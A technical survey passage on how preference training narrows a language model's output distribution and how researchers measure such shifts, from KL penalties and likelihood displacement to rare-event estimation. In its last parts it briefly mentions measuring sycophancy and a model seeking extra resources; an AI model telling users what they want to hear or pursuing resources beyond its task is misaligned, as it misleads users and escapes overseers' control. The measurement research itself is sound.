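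Amplifying the majority is sometimes useful. A split of 80 to 20 can mean that a fifth of the judges want something different, or that all the judges want the same thing and make mistakes a fifth of the time. The Bradley-Terry model can't distinguish these cases. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagree on 37% of comparisons in HH-RLHF, a widely used preference dataset, and that much of this disagreement may be noise. Where it is noise, favouring the majority helps correct the raters' mistakes. On a matter of taste, such as whether a reply should be blunt, it removes a preference that some people really have.

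The reference model can also keep a response rare even when most judges prefer it. Suppose that 60% of judges prefer a blunt reply to a warm one, but the reference model gives the warm reply 99% of their combined probability. At $\beta = 1$, training raises the odds of blunt to warm from 1:99 to 1.5:99, so the blunt reply still gets only 1.5%. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme form of this **preference collapse**, in which the reference model's probabilities are so lopsided that the trained model's probabilities barely reflect a preference that the reward model records correctly. Lowering $\beta$ reduces the reference model's influence but can exaggerate the judges' majority. The blunt reply would get 37% at $\beta = 0.1$ and 97% at $\beta = 0.05$.

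Xiao and colleagues tested how unevenly real reference models spread probability by drawing two responses to each prompt from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B and comparing their probabilities. One response usually had nearly all of their combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more evenly spread. A short reply can be millions of times more probable than a long one that takes the same view, and Xiao and colleagues suggest length as a likely cause of the imbalance. Because the test compares single wordings, the tones or opinions themselves could still have fairly even shares of the probability.

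### Does the KL penalty prevent collapse?

Researchers give opposite answers to this question. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the objective itself causes the loss of variety. Optimising it perfectly produces $\pi^*$, which with common settings concentrates on a small group of similar responses. A better optimiser would not help, because it would only get closer to $\pi^*$.

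The formula produces this concentration in two ways. When two responses earn different rewards, the odds between them change exponentially with the gap. With $\beta$ at 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues use as an example of a low value, a gap of 0.01 points multiplies the odds by about 22,000. When the rewards are equal, training preserves the reference model's bias. If two warm phrasings both earn 1 point and one was 29 times as common as the other before training, it will still be 29 times as common afterwards, however low $\beta$ is. Equal rewards are normal on checkable tasks, where every correct answer scores 1.

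*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), by contrast, proves under the heading "KL and entropy regularization prevent mode collapse" that the best model gives every option a probability above zero, as long as the reference model does. In the three-tone example at $\beta = 0.1$, every tone still has a probability above zero, although 99.99% of replies are warm and 7 in 10 billion are blunt. The proof is compatible with the earlier result, which concerns how probability is divided among the options rather than whether each option has any.

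There is a similar disagreement about what causes the collapse. Slocum and colleagues blame the KL penalty, while *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) blames the maximisation of average reward and treats the penalty as a force that merely opposes it. The second description fits better with what happens when the penalty is removed. As Korbak and colleagues point out, the best model then puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. But Slocum and colleagues have identified a real limitation of the penalty, which shows up when we split it into two parts:

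$$-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \underbrace{-\sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \pi(y \mid x)}_{\text{entropy}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}_{\text{closeness to the reference}}$$

The entropy part of the KL penalty rewards variety, and the other part rewards text to which the reference model assigns high probability. Standard RLHF gives both the same weight, $\beta$, so developers can't increase the reward for variety without also tying the model more closely to the reference.

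### Objectives with a different optimum

If the objective causes the concentration, changing the objective should change the concentration. Several proposals modify the objective, and the table gives the best solution for each, leaving out the rescaling.

| Objective | Best solution |
|---|---|
| Reward alone | All probability on the highest-scoring responses |
| Reward with KL penalty | $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\, e^{r/\beta}$ |
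| Preference matching (Xiao and colleagues) | $e^{r}$ |
| Soft Preference Learning (Slocum and colleagues) | $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\beta/\alpha}\, e^{r/\alpha}$ |
| MARA (GX-Chen and colleagues) | Equal probability for every response that scores well enough |

Preference matching keeps only the entropy part, with a weight of 1. The model's odds then equal the judges' odds, and the reference model has no influence. But the reference model also kept the text fluent. Meaningless strings vastly outnumber sensible replies, and the reward model does not reliably give them low scores. Lower perplexity generally means more natural text. When Xiao and colleagues trained OPT-1.3B this way, its perplexity was over 2,300, compared with about 7 for standard RLHF. They therefore restricted the method to responses to which the reference model assigns a reasonably high probability. The restricted version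 reduced the mismatch between the model's preferences and the reward model's by 29% on Llama-2-7B and 41% on OPT-1.3B.

Soft Preference Learning keeps both parts but gives entropy its own weight, $\alpha$. The ratio $\alpha/\beta$ acts like a temperature for whole responses instead of single tokens. Slocum and colleagues asked Mistral models for two-sentence stories about a doctor. When they sampled a DPO-trained model at a token temperature of 1.4, its stories sometimes broke down into fragments of code. A model trained with $\alpha/\beta = 2$ gave varied and mostly readable stories, though quality still fell when they raised the ratio much further.

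MARA, short for mode anchored reward augmentation, changes the rewards. Two responses have equal probability in $\pi^*$ when the difference in their rewards exactly offsets the difference in their reference probabilities:

$$r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}$$

MARA picks as an anchor a good response that is likely under the reference model, and raises the rewards of other good responses until this equation holds. The rarer of the two warm phrasings above would need an extra $0.1 \times \log 29 \approx 0.34$ points at $\beta = 0.1$. Because MARA equalises the probabilities of responses and not tones, a tone with many acceptable wordings would still get a larger share than a tone with few. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes dividing the reward by the current probability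 of the outcome, so that outcomes end up with shares proportional to their rewards.

### When the prediction fails

Korbak and colleagues distinguish choosing a target from reaching it. The formula for $\pi^*$ can go wrong at either step.

The target itself contains zeros if the judges are unanimous. If blunt replies lose every comparison, then $p = 1$ for the replies that beat them, and no finite gap in reward fits the data perfectly. The loss keeps falling as the blunt reward goes to minus infinity, where $e^{r/\beta}$ is zero for every $\beta$. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues raised this problem in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. According to the summary in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023), they claim that DPO overfits when preferences are unanimous or nearly so, and in effect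 ignores the KL penalty.

Small datasets can make preferences look unanimous when they aren't. If each pair has one label, the winner has won 100% of the recorded comparisons, even if 40% of judges would have chosen the other response. In practice, the reward gap between the two responses stays finite because training stops after a limited number of steps and the network shares its parameters across many pairs with conflicting labels. But the size of the gap then depends on when training stopped as well as on what the judges preferred.

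IPO, the alternative from Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, replaces the log-odds of winning with the probability of winning. A probability lies between 0 and 1, so in the ideal solution at $\beta = 0.1$, the odds between two responses can change by a factor of at most $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* argues that IPO's training loss, like DPO's, controls only the ratio between the probabilities of the two responses in a pair. With too few pairs, many models fit the data equally well, and some are far from the reference model.

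The three-tone example shows how much freedom this leaves. Suppose each tone is a single response, the model starts at 60% neutral, 30% warm and 10% blunt, and the dataset only compares warm with blunt. Training could produce a model that is 30% warm, 0.01% blunt and 69.99% neutral, or one that is 3% warm, 0.001% blunt and 96.999% neutral. The odds of warm to blunt are 3,000 to 1 in both, so their DPO loss is identical. But in the second model, the preferred warm tone has lost nine tenths of its original share to neutral, which no judge evaluated.

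Razin and colleagues, whose one-token experiments produced such losses, call the effect **likelihood displacement**: the training loss falls, but so does the average log-probability of the preferred responses. The effect is harmless if the probability moves to equally good responses. But in a larger experiment that used direct preference training to try to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse unsafe requests, the model's refusal rate on a standard test fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, because probability moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers.

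In these experiments, displacement was strongest when the network represented the two responses in a pair similarly. The similarity score adds up the network's internal vectors over each response, takes the inner product of the two sums, and subtracts the squared length of the preferred response's sum. Removing high-scoring pairs prevented the fall in refusals and worked better than adding an SFT term to the loss. Responses that differ only in tone might well be similar in this sense, although the experiments did not test tone.

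RLHF has a different weakness, because it learns from a limited number of sampled responses. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (Li, Galhotra and Cardie, 2026) simulates a model that chooses among 300 responses, with two groups of correct answers that all earn a reward of 1. The formula predicts that the odds between the groups will never change. But each update in the simulation used only 8, 16 or 32 samples, and chance differences between the groups built up. In 92% of 900 runs, one group became so rare that a batch contained fewer than one example of it on average. Only 2.6% of those groups recovered within the next 200 updates.

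The simulation represents reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, but any method that trains a model on its own samples has the same problem, because a reply that never appears in a batch cannot earn a reward. The KL penalty helps little if the software estimates it from the same samples. In our example, the blunt tone starts at 10%, so with eight replies per prompt it would appear in fewer than one reply per batch on average, even at the start of training.

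Limited capacity can also stop a model from reaching the target. In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, Dymetman considers a reward of 1 for valid outputs and 0 for all others. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the ideal solution becomes the base model with its invalid outputs removed, so the valid ones keep their relative probabilities. He then trains a tiny model to write three-token sequences, which are valid when the first and last tokens match. The model predicts the last token from the middle one alone, so it cannot represent the ideal solution. At $\beta = 0.2$ it put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat a single token. At $\beta = 0.1$ it put 97% on one of them. The ideal solution gives about half the probability to the six valid sequences with a different middle token.

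Removing that restriction didn't fully solve the problem, because ordinary gradient training still collapsed at small values of $\beta$. A large language model is far more flexible than this toy model, so the size of the effect in a large model is unknown. But the example shows that a low $\beta$ can destroy variety among equally rewarded responses, even though the formula for $\pi^*$ rules this out.

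Some recipes drop the KL penalty, including the reinforcement learning stage of Olmo 3 Think. With $\beta = 0$ the formula no longer applies. If several responses tie for the highest reward, a model that always gives the same one scores as well on the objective as a model that spreads its probability over all of them. The reference model then affects the result only as the starting point for training, and the result also depends on the samples, the algorithm and the number of training steps.

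## What do the models' own probabilities show?

A researcher who has a model's weights from before and after training can measure what the training did by running both versions on the same text. A language model can score text that it didn't write. Given a prompt and a finished response, one pass through the network produces the probability distribution for the next token at every position in the response. The researcher can then compare the two models' distributions at each position.

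Both models must divide text into the same tokens. The prompt format also matters, because developers train assistants on a template that marks where the user's turn ends, and a base model may never have seen that template. The comparison includes the effects of other training stages unless the earlier model comes from just before preference training.

### How often the trained model departs from the base model

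The simplest comparison uses ranks. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, carried it out in three steps:

1. The trained model answers a prompt, always choosing its most probable token.
2. At each position, the base model receives the prompt and the answer so far, and the researcher sorts the vocabulary by the base model's probabilities.
3. The place of the trained model's token in that list is its base rank.

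"The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs" calls a position unshifted if the base model ranks the aligned model's chosen token first, marginal if it ranks the token second or third, and shifted if it ranks the token fourth or lower. For Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat on 1,000 prompts, 77.7% of positions were unshifted, 14.5% marginal and 7.8% shifted. The paper's summary of three 7B pairs gives a slightly lower range for shifted positions, 5% to 7%. Llama-2-Chat had both SFT and RLHF, but the other two assistants, Vicuna and Mistral-Instruct, had only SFT, so a low share of shifted positions is not specific to preference training.

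The shifted tokens were mostly words that set the manner of a reply, such as "Hello", "Thank", "However" and "Remember", or words used in refusals, such as "sorry" and "cannot". Factual words were mostly unshifted. In an answer about a dog breed, the name "Chihuahua" and the animal's weight and length were the base model's first choices too. The differences also shrank as the response went on. After about five tokens the average base rank was below 5, and near the end the base model often gave the trained model's token a probability close to 1.

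*Nudging* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024) repeated the test with larger models and found that the shifts cluster where the base model gives no token a high probability. On school maths problems, Llama-2-70B and its chat version chose different tokens at over 90% of the positions where the base model's top token had a probability below 10%. The top token had a probability below 50% at only 11% of all positions, but these accounted for more than 80% of the shifts.

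Later studies separate SFT from reinforcement learning, though only for mathematics. The Qwen Pilot Team (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, compared whole distributions instead of ranks, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence. For a base distribution $P$ and a trained distribution $Q$ it is

$$\mathrm{JS}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q)$$

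The divergence is 0 when the distributions are identical and never exceeds $\log 2$, or about 0.69. The team started from Qwen2.5-32B and examined two versions trained by reinforcement learning on checkable problems. On competition problems, the divergence was close to zero at more than 98% of positions for the version with stricter limits on each update. It was close to zero at more than 83% of positions for the other version, which had looser limits and no KL penalty. SFT on the same base model changed many more positions throughout the response. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) likewise reports larger KL divergences and rank shifts after SFT than after reinforcement learning for Qwen3-14B.

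One plausible reason is that SFT trains a model to imitate text from other sources, while reinforcement learning makes text the model produced more or less likely. RLHF also trains on the model's own samples, so it might leave most positions unchanged too, but neither study tested that.

### Do few shifted tokens mean a small change?

Lin and colleagues argued that their results support the "superficial alignment hypothesis", the idea that post-training mainly teaches a base model to write like an assistant. They also showed that a base model could match some trained assistants when its prompt included three example answers in an assistant's style. This is good evidence that much of the knowledge, and the style itself, was already available in the base model, but it doesn't show that the change in tone is small.

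Suppose a response has 200 tokens, of which 7.8%, or about 16, are shifted. A token that the base model ranks fourth or lower has a probability of at most 25%. The base model would therefore choose all 16 shifted tokens at most once in 4.3 billion attempts, even if every other token were certain. It might reach the same tone through other wordings, but the share of shifted positions doesn't measure how often.

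One early token can also set the tone of everything after it. Suppose the base model would open its reply to the leaf blower question with "Yes", while the trained model opens with "That noise can really wear you down, and I'm". Given the trained model's opening, both models may well continue with "sorry". The whole tone of the reply would have changed, but it would contain only one or two shifted tokens and dozens of unshifted ones.

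Fei and colleagues turned this effect into a method. A large base model writes the answer, and a small assistant supplies a word whenever the probability of the base model's top token falls below a threshold. In one example, Llama-2-70B gave a wrong answer to a subtraction problem straight away. When the assistant inserted "Sure, I'd" and later "So, let's", the base model worked through the problem and got it right. On a test set of school maths problems, the base model alone solved 10% and Llama-2-7B-Chat alone solved 25.5%. Together they solved 46.2%, close to the 48.5% of Llama-2-70B-Chat, although the small assistant supplied only about a tenth of the tokens.

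*Sparse but Critical* reports a similar experiment, in which inserting a small fraction of the trained model's tokens into the base model's solutions gradually recovered the gains from reinforcement learning. Inserting a similarly small number of the base model's tokens into the trained model's solutions erased those gains. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that the tokens that matter are easiest to identify by the signed change in their log-probability. Choosing tokens this way recovered the trained model's accuracy with fewer replacements than choosing them by entropy or divergence, which measure size but not direction.

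Another weakness of the rank test is that it uses text the assistant wrote. At position 50, the base model is continuing 49 tokens of the assistant's prose, and Lin and colleagues note that a base model can fluently complete an answer that begins "Thank you for asking! The". Agreement at later positions therefore shows that the base model can keep up a style once it is in place, but reveals little about what the base model would have written by itself. A researcher can run the test in reverse by having the base model write the responses and looking up each token's rank in the trained model. The test text would then include blunt openings that training has made rare, which a comparison along the assistant's own answers would miss.

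Ranks also don't reflect changes in probability that leave the order intact. If "That" was already the most probable opening and rises from 35% to 99%, its position still counts as unshifted. Some of the words on Lin and colleagues' list affect an answer's content as well as its style. "Cannot" can turn an answer into a refusal, and "However" can introduce an objection.

### The probability of a whole response

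The log-probability ratio avoids the problem with ranks. For a fixed response $y$ of $T$ tokens, it is

$$\Delta(y) = \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{before}}(y \mid x)} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log\frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})}{\pi_{\mathrm{before}}(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})}$$

To measure how training changed the probability of a response, a researcher runs both models on it and records the log-probability each assigns to every token. The researcher then subtracts the earlier model's value from the later model's for each token and adds up the differences. The sum should include the end marker, because training can change how likely a model is to end its response. A positive total means the response has become more probable, and the individual differences show where in the text the change happened.

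Small differences in token probability add up over a reply. If each token of a 100-token reply loses 0.05 in log-probability, which is about 5% of its probability, the whole reply becomes about 150 times less probable. Dividing the total change in log-probability by the number of tokens makes replies of different lengths easier to compare, but the average no longer shows how much less probable the whole reply has become.

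A single ratio mixes the effects of tone, content and length. To isolate the effect of tone, a researcher can rewrite an answer in several tones, keeping the position and reasons the same and the length as close as possible. The table shows invented values for three rewrites of an answer that supports a leaf blower ban.

| Rewrite | Log-probability before | Log-probability after | Change, Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
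| Blunt | −70 | −83 | −13 |
| Warm | −80 | −65 | +15 |
| Formal | −75 | −74 | +1 |

The raw values depend heavily on the wording, but subtracting one column from the other removes much of that effect. Subtracting the blunt change from the warm change gives

$$\Delta(y_{\text{warm}}) - \Delta(y_{\text{blunt}}) = 15 - (-13) = 28$$

so the odds of this warm reply over this blunt one have risen by a factor of $e^{28}$, or about 1.4 trillion. If the training reached the exact optimum of the RLHF objective, the difference would also equal the gap in reward divided by $\beta$, because $\log Z(x)$ is the same for both replies and cancels. With $\beta = 0.1$, the gap would be 2.8 points, which corresponds to judges who prefer the warm reply 94% of the time. That last step requires the reference model as the starting point. With a base model in its place, the difference would include the effect of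 SFT.

One set of rewrites proves little, because a single unusual word can move a log-probability by several points. It is better to use many questions and several paraphrases within each tone. If two blunt paraphrases differ by 12 points, a 12-point difference between a blunt and a warm reply may have nothing to do with tone. Whoever writes the paraphrases can also bias the result. Warm rewrites by an AI assistant may gain probability because they sound like an assistant, and mixing human and machine rewrites would help reveal this.

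Even a good set of rewrites can't measure the overall share of blunt replies, because training may have shifted probability to blunt wordings outside the set. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, probability shifted to other spellings of "Yes".

### KL divergence in both directions

Averaging the log-probability ratio over all responses gives a KL divergence, and its direction depends on which model supplies the responses:

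$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right], \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The first, the penalty in RLHF, is called reverse KL. The second is called forward KL.

Nobody can compute either average exactly for responses of ordinary length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about $10^{470}$ possible responses of 100 tokens. Researchers therefore draw a sample from one model and score it with both. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, examine the two most common formulas for reverse KL. Writing $\rho_t$ for the reference model's probability of token $t$ divided by the trained model's, they are

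$$\mathrm{K1} = \sum_t -\log \rho_t, \qquad \mathrm{K3} = \sum_t \left(\rho_t - 1 - \log \rho_t\right)$$

K1 and K3 are both correct on average. If the trained model gives a sampled token a probability of 25% and the reference model gives it 50%, then $\rho_t = 2$, and the token adds −0.69 to K1 and +0.31 to K3. K1 can therefore be negative for a particular sample, although the true divergence never is. K3 has no negative terms and usually varies less from sample to sample.

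A formula that is accurate for measurement can still fail as a training penalty. Shah and colleagues show that K1's gradient averages zero when K1 is added directly to the training loss, so it doesn't pull the model back towards the reference at any value of $\beta$. Two developers who report the same $\beta$ may therefore have restrained their models to very different degrees.

Forward and reverse KL can differ greatly when training nearly eliminates a tone. Suppose 10% of the reference model's replies are blunt, and training cuts this share to one in ten billion without changing the relative proportions of the other replies. Reverse KL is then 0.105 and forward KL is 1.98. If the blunt share falls by another factor of ten billion, reverse KL stays at 0.105 and forward KL rises to 4.28. Reverse KL barely changes because it weights each reply by how often the trained model produces it, and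 the trained model already produces almost no blunt replies.

In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured both forward and reverse KL in reinforcement learning on mathematics. They took the best checkpoint of a Qwen2.5-Math-7B model as the reference and trained it for another 100 steps with different penalty strengths ($\beta$). As $\beta$ increased, reverse KL fell sharply, but forward KL fell much more slowly. They conclude that a model can drop many of the reference model's solutions without a large penalty.

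Forward KL is also practical to estimate because it uses replies sampled from the reference model. In the leaf blower example, 1,000 of these replies would include about 100 blunt ones, and scoring those with the trained model would show how improbable they had become. Measuring the same drop by sampling the trained model would take tens of billions of replies. But scoring covers only the reference model's wordings, so it overstates the drop in bluntness if the trained model is blunt in new ways.

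### How many continuations remain plausible

Entropy measures how widely a single model spreads its probability. For the next token it is $H = -\sum_v P(v) \log P(v)$, and $e^H$ is the effective number of choices. Four equally likely tokens give an effective number of 4. If one of the four has 97% of the probability and the others have 1% each, the effective number is about 1.2.

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, extend this to whole responses with the **branching factor**, the effective number of plausible next tokens per step:

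$$B(x) = \exp\left(\frac{1}{N} H(Y_{1:N} \mid x)\right)$$

where $H(Y_{1:N} \mid x)$ is the entropy over all responses of up to $N$ tokens. Since nobody can list all of those responses either, they sampled 50 per prompt. For short responses, they averaged the entropy at each position. For long ones, they averaged the negative log-probability of the sampled tokens, which approaches the same value as the response gets longer.

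One study compared base and post-trained Llama-2 and Llama-3 models on tasks including exam questions, news writing and stories. The branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step, was typically two to five times lower after post-training. The gap was widest at the start of a response, where the branching factor could fall from 12 to 1.2. The study suggests that this is why the choice of decoder settings matters less for assistants. On science questions, switching from the default setting to the loosest cut accuracy by 19% for the base Llama-3-70B but only 3% for the post-trained version. The difference was smaller for the 8B models, where accuracy fell by 31% for the base model and 20% for the post-trained one.

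The branching factor also tended to decline over the course of a response, in both base models and assistants, even when the prompt was a string of random characters. To find out why, Yang and colleagues replaced the beginning of a response with random tokens and let the model continue. The branching factor jumped and then fell again, in both base and post-trained models. So the range of likely next tokens narrows as a model builds on its own text, and post-training makes that range much narrower from the start.

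In another experiment, they used Fei and colleagues' insertion method to add single words from Llama-3-8B-Instruct to the output of the base model, Llama-3-70B. A few inserted words, mostly near the beginning, lowered the base model's branching factor. This suggests that assistant-like openings lead into predictable continuations that the base model had already learned.

Most of these comparisons cover post-training as a whole, but Yang and colleagues also measured some stages separately on a story-writing task. In OLMo-2 7B, SFT lowered the branching factor by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5%. In the 13B model, DPO had the larger effect, lowering it by 25.6% compared with 14.9% for SFT. In another set of models, SFT reduced it from 4.05 to 2.35, and either DPO or RLHF with PPO then reduced it to about 2.17. An iterative version of DPO, which collects new preferences on the model's latest outputs,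 preserved more variety.

The branching factor is an average per token, so even a small drop compounds over a long response. Over 100 tokens, the step from 2.35 to 2.17 would shrink the effective number of responses by a factor of $(2.35/2.17)^{100}$, or about 2,900.

In *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, Tomihari (2026) tracked entropy during reinforcement learning. He trained a Pythia 2.8B model, already fine-tuned with SFT, against a reward model that scores general responses, so his setup is closer to ordinary RLHF than the maths experiments are. He measured the entropy of only the first token, which depends on the prompt alone, so differences in earlier generated text couldn't affect the comparison. Entropy fell steadily during training. When he split the training data by reward and trained on each part for one pass, entropy ended at 1.52 for the high-reward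 part and 2.44 for the low-reward part.

His explanation is that the network represents different contexts with similar internal vectors. Their average cosine similarity was 0.61, where 1 would mean that they all pointed the same way. An update that rewards a token in one context therefore tends to make it more probable in others. If warm openings earn high rewards on some prompts, they could spread this way to prompts where no judge favored warmth, although Tomihari did not test tone.

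Entropy and the branching factor don't show which options have disappeared. A model that is always blunt can have the same branching factor as one that is always warm. Both measures also barely reflect rare tones, since a reply with a probability of one in a thousand and one with a probability of one in ten billion both add almost nothing to the entropy. Yang and colleagues used top-p sampling at 0.9 for their main measurements, which excludes some of these rare replies.

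### Estimating a probability too small to sample

When blunt replies are too rare to sample directly, importance sampling can still estimate their share. It draws replies from a different model, $q$, that is blunt more often, and corrects for the difference:

$$P(\text{blunt} \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)}\, \mathbf{1}[y \text{ is blunt}]\right]$$

The last factor is 1 for a blunt reply and 0 for any other. For $q$ we could use the same model with "be blunt" added to the prompt. Suppose the instructed model writes 1,000 replies, 900 of them blunt, and each of those 900 is a million times less probable without the instruction. The estimated share of blunt replies without the instruction is then $900 \times 10^{-6} / 1{,}000$, or nine in ten million.

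Real correction factors vary far more, and a few replies with large factors can dominate the estimate. If the altered model never writes a kind of blunt reply that the original does, the estimate will be too low, and the error won't be visible in the sample. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, keep the two models close by altering the network's internal activations only as much as necessary and mixing in the original model's probabilities. On harmful replies, their method matched direct estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It needed about a twentieth of the usual number to estimate rates of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) derives upper and lower bounds for this kind of estimate, and a wide gap between them is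 a sign that the sampling has gone badly.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need a second model. Suppose a model has begun 100 replies, each with a weight of 0.01, and two of them look as if they might turn out blunt. The method sorts the replies into groups, then copies or discards some within each group, so that it continues with 50 that might turn out blunt and 50 others. Those first 50 share the original two replies' total weight of 0.02, so each has a weight of 0.0004. If five of them end up blunt and none of the other 50 do, the estimated rate of blunt replies is $5 \times 0.0004$, or 0.2%.

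The model repeats this at several points in the reply. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average however the groups are chosen, though a poor grouping makes it noisy. They use the network's internal activations to spot promising beginnings. The same sample can also be used with several definitions of bluntness, which helps when researchers disagree about borderline cases.

Other work estimates how often a rare output occurs across many prompts. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) compared methods for estimating how often a random input would make a particular token the model's top choice. They picked tokens with true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, measured on about 4.3 billion random inputs. Each method could use only 65,536 runs of the model. The most accurate approach was to search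 for inputs that trigger the token, then correct for the bias the search introduces. A second approach split the activations from each ordinary input into two parts and recombined the parts across inputs, turning $n$ observations into $n^2$ artificial ones. It was less accurate, but it doesn't require finding an input that triggers the token.

The models in this experiment had at most four layers, the inputs were strings of independently drawn tokens, and each output was a single token. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) worked with similarly small models and found problems with both approaches. Input searches often found no trigger and returned an estimate of zero, while recombining activations tended to overestimate rare events. Their method moves through the activations in stages, each closer to the rare output. It often did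 better when over- and underestimates counted equally, but it depends on an approximate model of which activations are normal.

The probability of a long output is usually tiny, so Jones and colleagues compute the probability of an informative keyword instead. From these probabilities, they forecast how often prompts that are especially likely to produce the keyword will occur in deployment, even when none appeared in testing. But a keyword is a poor substitute for a tone, because a reply can be blunt without containing any particular word.

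Every estimate that covers whole replies therefore needs a judge to decide which replies count, and the judge's mistakes limit what the estimate can measure. If a classifier wrongly labels one warm reply in 10,000 as blunt, the estimate will settle near one in 10,000 even when the true share is one in ten billion. More efficient sampling can't correct this, because it only gives a more precise estimate of how often the classifier labels a reply blunt.

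## How can a shift be measured from samples alone?

Many commercial models return text but few or none of the probabilities behind it. Outsiders can still compare what a model writes before and after training, in four steps:

1. Choose a set of prompts, and keep the prompts and the decoder settings the same throughout.
2. Collect several replies to every prompt from each model.
3. Label every reply for style, tone or stance, without knowing which model wrote it.
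4. Compare how often each label occurs in the two sets of replies.

Two public versions of a commercial assistant usually differ in much more than preference training, so comparing them doesn't isolate its effect.

A program can label simple features of style by counting words, bullet points or replies that open with "Sorry". Anyone can repeat the count, but it doesn't distinguish "Sorry to hear that" from "Sorry, I can't help". A classifier, a network trained on labelled examples, is better at labelling tone. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used one in *Narrative Flattening* to label each sentence of a story with one of 28 emotions. When they grouped the emotions into families, the classifier's agreement with human annotators was 0.68 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

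The most flexible labeller is a judge model, a general language model given written instructions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) used one to sort replies to questions about gaining extra resources by whether the model sought the resource, declined it or hedged. The judge made one systematic error: when a model had misunderstood the question, the judge still put the reply in one of these three categories. An "unclear" category would cover such replies.

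### The size of the change

Suppose we send 60 prompts to both models and collect ten replies to each, so that each model writes 600. The judge labels 180 replies as warm before training and 420 after it. The warm share has risen from 30% to 70%, a difference of 40 points. If all the replies were independent, the margin of error at 95% confidence would be

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{600} + \frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{600}} \approx 0.05$$

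or about 5 points either way. The **odds ratio** compares the odds of a warm reply after training with the odds before it:

$$\frac{420/180}{180/420} \approx 5.4$$

For rare tones, the odds ratio is more informative than the difference in shares. If a tone goes from 0.1% to 1% of replies, its share rises by less than one percentage point, but its odds rise about tenfold.

An odds ratio for all prompts together can mislead, though. Suppose half the prompts went from 10% warm replies to 50%, and the other half from 50% to 90%. The overall share goes from 30% to 70%, an odds ratio of 5.4, but the odds on every prompt rose by a factor of 9. The formula for the best RLHF model applies to one prompt at a time, so 9 is the number to compare with it. Ten replies per prompt are too few to estimate each prompt's odds separately, because many prompts will have no warm replies. Conditional logistic regression,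 a standard method in medical statistics, estimates a common odds ratio from all the prompts by comparing replies only within the same prompt.

### Why uncertainty depends on the prompts

The margin of 5 points is right if every prompt had a 30% chance of a warm reply before training and a 70% chance after it. But the totals would be the same if 18 prompts always got warm replies from both models, 18 never did, and 24 went from never to always. The margin would then be about 12 points, because we would know only that 24 of 60 prompts changed, and a different set of 60 could easily have contained 18 or 30 that changed.

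The remedy is to calculate the change for each prompt and treat those 60 changes as the data. The standard error is $s_d/\sqrt{m}$, where $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the changes and $m$ is the number of prompts. The margin is 1.96 times the standard error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that standard errors on a reading test tripled once he accounted for several questions sharing one passage.

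Comparing the models prompt by prompt can also make the estimate more precise. In the example where half the prompts start at 10% and half at 50%, the margin is 4.7 points if we subtract within each prompt. It would be 8.5 points if each model had answered a different random set of prompts, because some of the difference could then come from the prompts.

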